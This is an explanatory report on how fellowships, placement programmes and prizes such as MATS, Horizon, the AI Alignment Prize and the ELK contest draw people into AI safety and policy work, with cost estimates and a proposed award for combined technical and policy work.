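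Survey results also depend on who replies and what counts as working in the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on making AI models behave as intended or on controlling them, and another 29% were doing such research independently. The total is 78%, but it includes independent researchers, who may be living on short grants. The share of all surveyed alumni in the field would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were in it, and 90% if all of them were. MATS said it was also looking up where each alumnus worked, which is a better method.

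Even a perfect count wouldn't give a programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. If 80 of 100 fellows enter the field and 60 of them would have done so anyway, the programme added 20 people. A programme could even have a negative effect. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that MATS had left them feeling they had no place in the field.

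Many may well have entered anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, so they must have been quite committed already. MATS's selectors also favour applicants with references from AI safety organisations, and these people already have contacts in the field. Choosing such applicants raises the 80% figure but probably reduces the counterfactual effect. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that a programme which accepts less committed people may keep fewer of them but has more scope to change what they do.

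Alumni think MATS has a large effect. Of those who answered in 2024, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it. Since "possibly" covers a lot, this gives little idea of how many publications depended on MATS. One person credited MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, which tests AI models. If that is right, a single fellow could justify the cost of a whole cohort, and counting the fellows who get jobs wouldn't capture that value.

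A programme can also help by getting people into the field sooner. If someone would otherwise have entered a year later, the programme adds one year of work, not a whole career. Evaluators should therefore ask when people start, as well as whether they do.

A fellowship that improves people's skills makes them more useful, but a stronger CV may only move them ahead of equally good candidates. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni said the programme had increased their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that they had got a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

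### Comparing fellows with near-misses

A programme can estimate its counterfactual effect by following applicants who almost got in. MATS, for example, could compare the 63 people it put on its waiting list for summer 2026 with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers, and check after three years how many in each group work in AI safety and in what jobs. The two groups should have been fairly similar when they applied, whereas a comparison with all 2,000 or so rejected applicants would mostly measure how good the selectors were.

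Even these groups won't be identical, because mentors preferred one of them. The programme could avoid this bias by drawing lots for, say, the last 40 places among 80 applicants whom mentors thought about equally good. Since applications predict performance so poorly, this would barely lower the quality of the cohort.

The comparison would need several rounds. With 63 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 55% and 78%. The same chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 75% would require about 330 people in each group, or a little over five rounds of this size. MATS now runs three rounds a year, so it could enrol that many people in under two years, though the results would take another three years.

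Many near-misses will also apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. If waitlisted people join a later cohort or another fellowship, the gap between the groups will shrink, and the comparison will measure the effect of one offer rather than of fellowships in general. The programme should still keep these people in the comparison, since dropping them would remove the most determined applicants from only one group.

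A more awkward problem is that fellows and near-misses compete for the same jobs. If employers can supervise only a fixed number of newcomers, a fellow who gets a job may take it from a near-miss. The comparison would then show a large gap between the two groups even though the field hadn't grown. A funder could check this by asking employers who their second choice was and whether they would have hired that person instead.

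### What each additional person costs

The table follows two imaginary programmes, one for research and one for placements, over three years. Everything in it is illustrative, but the spending is based on what real programmes offer. For each research fellow, MATS's stipend and a $24,000 compute budget come to $43,200, and the example adds $36,800 for housing, offices and staff. For each placement fellow, Horizon's middle salary, benefits, training money and relocation allowance come to $153,000, and the example adds $47,000 for selection, training and staff.

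| | Research programme | Placement programme |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,200 | 1,000 |
| Fellows | 120 | 40 |
| In a relevant job soon afterwards | 90 | 36 |
| Still in one after three years | 72 | 28 |
| Would have been in one anyway | 54 | 16 |
| Additional people after three years | 18 | 12 |
| Total cost | $9.6 million | $8 million |
| Cost per fellow | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost per person in a job after three years | $133,000 | $286,000 |
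| Cost per additional person | $533,000 | $667,000 |

The research programme costs less than half as much per fellow, but the gap is much smaller per additional person. It could easily turn out to be the more expensive programme by that measure. If 60 of the research fellows would have entered anyway, instead of 54, each additional person costs $800,000. If only 12 of the placement fellows would have entered anyway, the placement programme's cost per additional person falls to $500,000. Nobody seems to have measured how many fellows in either programme would have entered anyway, so a funder who chooses by cost per fellow is guessing which programme costs less per additional person.

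Fellows in the placement programme also do a total of 40 years of policy work during their placements. If that work is worth their salaries, $5.2 million of the programme's cost pays for it, leaving $2.8 million, or about $233,000 per additional person. The research fellows also produce useful work, but for only three months each.

Spread over three years, the costs in the table come to about $178,000 and $222,000 per additional person per year. The pay supplement in the earlier example cost nearly $200,000 a year for each extra hire, so neither method is clearly better value on these assumptions. But the yearly cost of a fellowship falls if people stay longer than three years, while an employer has to keep paying a supplement.

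### Good applicants whom the programmes lose

Many fellowships choose people for their research skills, even though the field also needs managers, organisers and political operators. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes how this can shut out generalists. Employers treat a fellowship as proof that someone knows the field and cares about it, but people without a research background are unlikely to get one and often have to rely on personal connections instead.

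MATS has begun to correct this. It now has tracks for founders and organisers and for policy and governance, and encourages applications from policy professionals who write well and know how government works. Applicants to these tracks skip the coding test. Whether this works depends on the mentors, who still make the final choice and may prefer candidates who resemble themselves.

TechCongress has the opposite bias, toward technologists. For 2026 it also wanted one or two fellows from fields such as criminal justice and space, and invited people who had worked in journalism or law in those fields to apply.

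Keeping in touch with rejected applicants is easier than finding new ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes list similar programmes that are still open in their rejection emails, and tell applicants if they met the standard but were rejected for lack of space. Strong applicants who narrowly missed out could also go straight to interviews at another programme. With applicants' permission, organisations could share a database of them. All of this would cost very little, and a programme could adopt the first two suggestions without anyone else's cooperation.

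Sharing the early application stages would also save time. MATS tells applicants to set aside a few hours for the first form. At three hours each, 2,200 applicants spend 6,600 hours on it, or more than three years of full-time work. If five programmes accepted the same form and reasoning test, anyone applying to all five would save most of that effort, and the programmes could compare their choices.

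### Fellows who finish without a job

Fellows can do well in a fellowship and still not find a job afterwards. Frontier AI companies, for example, often have their existing engineers fill the jobs that involve applying safety research to products. Independent research is an option, but one MATS alumnus, who had applied for years to every AI safety job that fitted their circumstances, found living on short-term grants too stressful to continue.

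After the fellowship, MATS offers an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and it accepts more than 80% of those who apply. The extra time can help a fellow turn a promising project into a publication and give an employer longer to judge the fellow, which is what hiring managers asked for. It can also postpone the problem of finding a job. A six-month extension costs at least $46,080 in stipends, so the programme should agree with each fellow at the start which jobs the extension is meant to lead to.

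TechCongress lets its more experienced fellows stay for an extra month, partly to look for work, and pays for up to three sessions with a career coach. This help is sensible but comes rather late. A fellow on a six-month placement should start asking about jobs by the third month, because her host may need the remaining months to get a post approved.

The best precaution is to ask hosts about vacancies before choosing the cohort. A programme that wants to place 40 people could ask each host whether it expects to have a funded post in a year and whether a fellow could legally move into it. If only ten say yes to both, the programme can recruit fewer people, look for other hosts or set aside money to split first-year salaries with employers. Some hosts should be outside the federal government, in case of another hiring freeze.

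### Privately paid fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder whose money comes mainly from a Facebook co-founder, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Many of them came through Horizon. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime for AI, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

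Critics saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, and licensing could protect established companies from new competitors. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was placing its people in Congress, where they might help write the laws governing it.

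Horizon replied that it doesn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, which is hostile to the programme, reports that Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the two organisations were separate and denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) summarised Politico's findings as covert influence. "Covert" seems unfair, at least for the fellow in Blumenthal's office, because Politico found his work at OpenAI listed in his biography on Horizon's website.

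These replies address the charge that a donor gives fellows orders, but a donor can have influence without doing so. If a fellowship attracts mostly people who already worry about catastrophic risks, congressional offices will hear more about those risks than about, say, discrimination by hiring software, even if the programme doesn't screen applicants for their views. But these offices chose their fellows and could ignore them. An office with no technical adviser may have to rely on company lobbyists, who have a more direct interest in the outcome.

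House ethics rules allow outside organisations to pay fellows, as long as the fellows' duties don't benefit the sponsor. This restriction works well enough when a company lends an employee to a committee. It is harder to apply when the sponsor is Horizon, a non-profit with nothing to sell, because any financial interest belongs to its donor or a company the donor once supported.

TechCongress says it holds itself to a stricter standard than the congressional rules. No funder provides more than 20% of its budget, and funders have no influence over who becomes a fellow or where fellows go. It also serves both parties equally and takes no policy positions. Because of the cap, the programme can survive losing any one donor, so its staff have less reason to please donors. But the cap also requires at least five funders, which a new AI programme would struggle to find when so few donors work in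 the field. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also among the funders MATS thanks.

A programme that can't meet the cap could publish its donors and the amounts they give, and list each fellow's office and subjects. It could also keep fellows away from bills that would directly affect a company they recently worked for. Congress could instead pay for its own fellows. Stipends for fifteen fellows at TechCongress's higher rate would cost about $1.45 million a year, though members would have to vote for the money.

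## Using prizes and honours

A donor who can't afford a fellowship programme may be able to afford a prize. An inducement prize goes to whoever solves a problem the organiser has stated in advance, while an honour rewards past work, often done over many years. An organiser who can't describe the solution in advance can give an honour, but people who hope to win one have to guess what the judges will like.

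Either kind of award could draw people into combined technical and policy work. The money might fund a winner's project for a few months, and people can learn from the publicity that a problem exists and that experts take it seriously. An award can also give a tenure committee a reason to value something like an engineer's two years of work on a technical standard, even if nobody on the committee can judge the standard. It would probably impress AI safety employers less, because they rely more on people they trust than on credentials.

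### Medals and money at agricultural shows

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) compares 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the society's records with British patents. The society announced its cash prizes and medals a year ahead. Engineers tested the machines, for example by measuring the force needed to pull a plough. The judges could withhold a prize, and in 1877 they awarded no gold medal for a machine that binds sheaves of corn because none worked well enough. An improved machine by Cyrus McCormick won it the next year.

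Cash prizes averaged only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine, so inventors must have wanted something else as well. Winners could advertise that the society had approved their product. Each extra medal was associated with 12% more entrants, while doubling the cash was associated with 7% more. Doubling the number of cash prizes at the same average value was associated with 23% more entrants, but making each prize larger didn't help.

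From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes between three groups of machines on a fixed cycle, so their timing didn't depend on the pace of invention. If it had instead favoured areas where inventors were already busy, the prizes would have looked more effective than they were. In those years, each extra medal was associated with 8% more patents, and with 18% more patents that somebody later paid £50 to renew. Doubling the cash raised patents by less than 1%. These results are fairly fragile, because the estimate for renewed patents weakened after accounting for cash prizes, and there was no clear effect on patents over the whole century.

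Inventors may also have neglected other machines to work on the ones with prizes. In the 2011 working paper, Brunt and his co-authors found no sign of this among repeat inventors. In the abstract of the journal version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) accept that redirected effort explains part of the increase. Redirection is a drawback if the aim is more invention overall, but a funder who wants engineers to leave capabilities research for AI governance would count it as success.

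A large prize can't make a problem solvable. In 1852 the same society offered £1,000 for a cheap alternative to Peruvian guano, an imported fertiliser. Nobody won it, according to Nesta, a British innovation charity.

### Whether a prize makes a subject grow

The evidence on honours comes mainly from science. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It links each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gives 11,539 topics. It then matches each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate, on measures such as papers, citations and newcomers, in the ten years before the prize.

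Ten years after a prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers than the matched topics, 33% more citations and 37% more new entrants. Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time. Extra funding doesn't seem to explain the difference, at least for topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, because those grants stayed flat after the prize. But 40% of the prizewinning topics didn't outgrow the topics they were matched with.

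Jin and his co-authors don't claim that the prizes caused the growth. Matching topics on past growth can't control for everything a committee knows about a topic's prospects. Judges hear talks and read drafts, so they may notice a breakthrough before it shows up in publication counts.

For example, suppose that 20 of every 100 topics are about to double in size and the other 80 won't grow. If 60% of the topics that judges pick are about to double, their picks will grow on average to 1.6 times their old size (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1). Only the usual 20% of the matched topics will double, so those will grow on average to 1.2 times their old size. The prizewinning topics will end up 33% larger than the matched ones even if the prize did nothing.

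The sample also comes from prizes listed on Wikipedia, so it probably leaves out many that disappeared unnoticed. A new AI prize is likely to have a smaller effect than the average famous one.

Growth was strongest after prizes for recent work, and single-discipline prizes were followed by more growth than general ones. Prize money made little difference. An honour for combined work should therefore reward recent achievements, but it will lack the advantage of a single-discipline prize.

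### The record in AI safety

The AI Alignment Prize rewarded writing on alignment over four rounds starting in late 2017, with money from Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano wrote in *Announcement* that the first round drew far more entries than they had hoped for, and they raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano led, held a larger contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), or getting a model to report honestly what it knows. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants had to propose a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. ARC offered $5,000 for any method that did, and up to $50,000 for one that seemed especially promising or required a new idea to defeat.

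The table uses *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, from the discussion forum LessWrong, for the four rounds and a summary by the Alignment Research Center for the 2022 contest. LessWrong gives the total for the four rounds as $50,000, but its figures for the individual rounds add up to $60,000.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
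| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Latent knowledge contest | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,391 |

Over the four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold, but the number of entrants fell by three-quarters. The extra money might have slowed the decline, but it didn't prevent it. The organisers closed the prize after the fourth round. The discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of the results suggests several reasons for the decline. Novelty had attracted people to the early rounds, and one entrant had felt discouraged by how polished the winning work was. One of the organisers thought the prize needed more prestige, which is hard to offer if you don't already have it.

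Readers also argued about whether the prize had changed what anyone did. One looked at all 16 awards and thought every winner either already worked on alignment or had the financial support to concentrate on it. A winner replied that he had developed his idea in his spare time, while doing research on molecule design. Another winner said that without the prize they would probably have written their essay much later or not at all. A few anecdotes can't settle the question, but they show that the prize had some counterfactual effect.

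The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 contest instead existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC", Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. One of the winners listed in ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Jacob Hilton, is now ARC's executive director. But he had already worked at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, so he wasn't new to AI. Nobody seems to have published what became of the other winners. No prize exceeded $20,000, less than half the maximum on offer.

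Essay contests can pay much more. In 2023 Open Philanthropy received 135 essays challenging its views on AI. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists two first prizes of $50,000 and second prizes of $37,500. An organiser said in the comments on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the entries hadn't changed the judges' views much, and that other staff might have chosen different winners.

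Benchmark competitions avoid that problem because a computer can score the entries. ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, rewards progress on puzzles that test AI capabilities. In 2025 it attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, although the grand prize went unclaimed. Its organisers were surprised in 2024 by how many well-funded start-ups changed their plans to compete. The prize rules required teams to share their work, but one team then chose not to. A safety contest with an equally clear score might also attract many entrants, but few policy questions can be scored that clearly.

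The newest awards are for work already done. Max Harms runs a fund for research on corrigibility, which means making AI systems accept correction. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000 in prizes, on top of $27,000 he had given in July. The $75,000 went to about two dozen researchers, an average of roughly $3,000 each. He planned to give more than $60,000 in December and hopes the prizes will become regular and large enough for researchers to aim for them.

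A named fellowship combines an honour with money for future work. According to ELLIS, a European research network, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences chose 28 researchers for its AI2050 fellowships in 2026, six senior and 22 early in their careers. The fellowships cover much more than safety.

### An honour for combined work

No award listed here is specifically for combining technical and policy work. The design below is a suggestion, and its numbers are illustrative.

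The prize would be open to anyone whose technical work in the past five years changed a rule, a standard or a decision about an AI system. Officials, company staff and academics could all enter, alone or in teams of up to four. A tester and a lawyer who wrote a threshold together should be able to share the award. Six awards of $25,000 each would go to people in their first ten years of work, since the agricultural prizes suggest that several awards attract more people than one large award. An established person would receive a medal without money, because a famous professor doesn't need $25,000.

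US law allows a federal employee to accept an outside cash award only if an ethics official agrees that it belongs to an established programme with written standards. The donor also can't have interests that the employee's work could substantially affect, so frontier AI companies shouldn't fund awards for the officials who test their models.

Judges can check whether somebody removed a danger, even though they can't count the harms that didn't happen as a result. XPRIZE faced a similar problem in a competition to detect and put out wildfires early. It tested the teams' technology under realistic conditions and awarded $4.55 million (XPRIZE, 2026).

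Suppose a tester finds that an attack gets past a model's safeguards 40% of the time, and an official uses the result to require a fix before release. As nominees for a prize, they could submit the original test, the decision as it stood before and after the test, and a letter from the person who made the decision. An independent tester could then repeat the attack and find it now works only 2% of the time. This would show that the risk fell and that the nominees' work was one reason, though it wouldn't prove that a criminal would have used the attack.

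Judges should give no extra points for the size of the imagined catastrophe, since that would reward whoever tells the most frightening story. They should also accept work that stops a useless rule or shows that an alarming result was wrong. The organisers would need a referee with security clearance to judge secret work.

A panel of nine judges could include technical testers, people who have written or enforced rules, and people who have to rely on the work of both, such as the head of security at a hospital group. The Czech AI Awards used 18 judges from research, business, education and public administration to choose among 127 public nominations, according to Hospodářské noviny's *AI Awards 2026 znají vítěze* (2026).

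A mixed jury could still reject combined work if every judge has to like all of it. In the earlier example about grant review, each judge liked half of the proposals, but two judges from the same field both liked 40%, while two from different fields both liked only 25%. Organisers can instead let either judge put a nominee on the shortlist. The pair from different fields would then pass 75% of nominees (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), and the pair from the same field 60% (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4). The full jury would need to check the shortlist carefully, because more weak work would also get through.

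The award should be yearly, with enough money set aside for ten years. One reader of the AI Alignment Prize results argued that people will start a six-month project only if they trust that the prize will still exist when they finish. Each year could have a theme, announced three years ahead. Researchers could then check whether more people publish or apply for jobs in the chosen area, as Brunt and his co-authors checked whether patents increased in theirs. There should always be an open category too, since the agricultural society abandoned its rotating themes partly because they delayed recognition of important inventions.

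A new award has no prestige of its own, but an established institution can lend it some. The Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute gives its award for AI-driven science jointly with the journal *Science* and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (张, 2026, *2026年AI驱动科学大奖获奖名单公布*). An honour for work that combines AI safety and policy would ideally have two hosts, perhaps a national academy of sciences and a professional body for public officials.

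### What the same money would pay for

The six cash awards would cost $150,000 a year. Nine judges working five days each at $1,000 a day would add $45,000, and a half-time administrator $70,000. Another $35,000 could pay for repeat tests and a ceremony, for a total of $300,000. Half of the budget would go on running the award, which is a large share, but cheap judging would make the award worth less to the winners. The cost of testing machines was a major reason the agricultural society later cut back its competitions.

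With $300,000 a year, a donor could instead pay two government specialists $140,000 each, if the law allowed it. The same sum would barely cover one early-career researcher at OpenAI. Hiring the specialists would certainly add two people's work, but nobody knows how much extra work the honour would prompt.

Over ten years the honour would cost $3 million. In the earlier examples, fellowships cost between $533,000 and $667,000 for each additional person, so the honour would have to bring in about five people to be equally good value. If 50 people a year would otherwise enter combined roles, five more over the decade would be an increase of only 1%. That is small compared with the 37% more entrants that Jin and his co-authors found, even if most of their figure has nothing to do with prizes.

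Nobody could detect a 1% increase among so few people. A donor would have to look for indirect evidence, for example by adding the award to half of the CVs in the experiment proposed earlier and seeing whether hiring committees rate those CVs more highly. This would work best once the award is a few years old, because committees won't be impressed by an award they have never heard of.

### Objections to prizes

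Prizes tend to go to people who already have a reputation. Jin and his co-authors cite research showing that as prizes have multiplied, a fairly small network of elite scientists and their students has won more and more of them. They also cite evidence that women in biomedicine win prizes with less money and prestige than men do. Jin and Uzzi (2021) report that the Nobel Committee has tried to diversify its membership and to advise nominators about unconscious bias.

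Organisers can exclude famous people. Harms deliberately passed over several of the most important thinkers on corrigibility, including Christiano, in favour of people who hadn't yet "made it". That gives the money to people who need it more, but may attract less publicity. A reader of the AI Alignment Prize results defended giving early prizes to established researchers, arguing that newcomers may need more than a year to believe in a prize and learn enough to compete. This is plausible, though the prize closed too soon to test it. Organisers can also avoid the choice by giving separate awards to senior and junior people.

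A harder objection to answer is that prizes favour work that is easy to judge. Judges can look at a new benchmark's score, but an official who spends a year persuading three agencies to use the same test can show them only a list of meetings. If the honour went mostly to benchmarks, it would encourage people to drop the policy half of their work. Letters from decision-makers would help, but officials with powerful friends would get them more easily. The organisers should publish how many nominees and winners came from each kind of job, and change the rules if officials keep losing.

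Prizes also can't replace a salary. One person who hadn't entered the AI Alignment Prize thought a competitive entry would have taken about a month. Even in the last round, prize money averaged $2,000 per entry, while a month's pay at $140,000 a year is about $11,700. The gap can be much wider in engineering. According to Brunt et al., 26 teams spent more than $100 million competing for a $10 million spaceflight prize. That is a bargain for the sponsor, but only people with savings or a generous employer can afford to compete.

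Grants pay people before they do the work. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for research and made its first awards to 60 projects in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts a typical grant at £50,000 to £1 million. Even a £50,000 grant is worth more than all four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize combined.

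People don't have to work unpaid in the hope of winning an honour for finished work, since most nominees will have had a salary while they did it. But an honour can't help someone who never got the job. If a donor knows a good tester whose institute can't afford to renew her contract, the donor should fund her post before paying for a medal.
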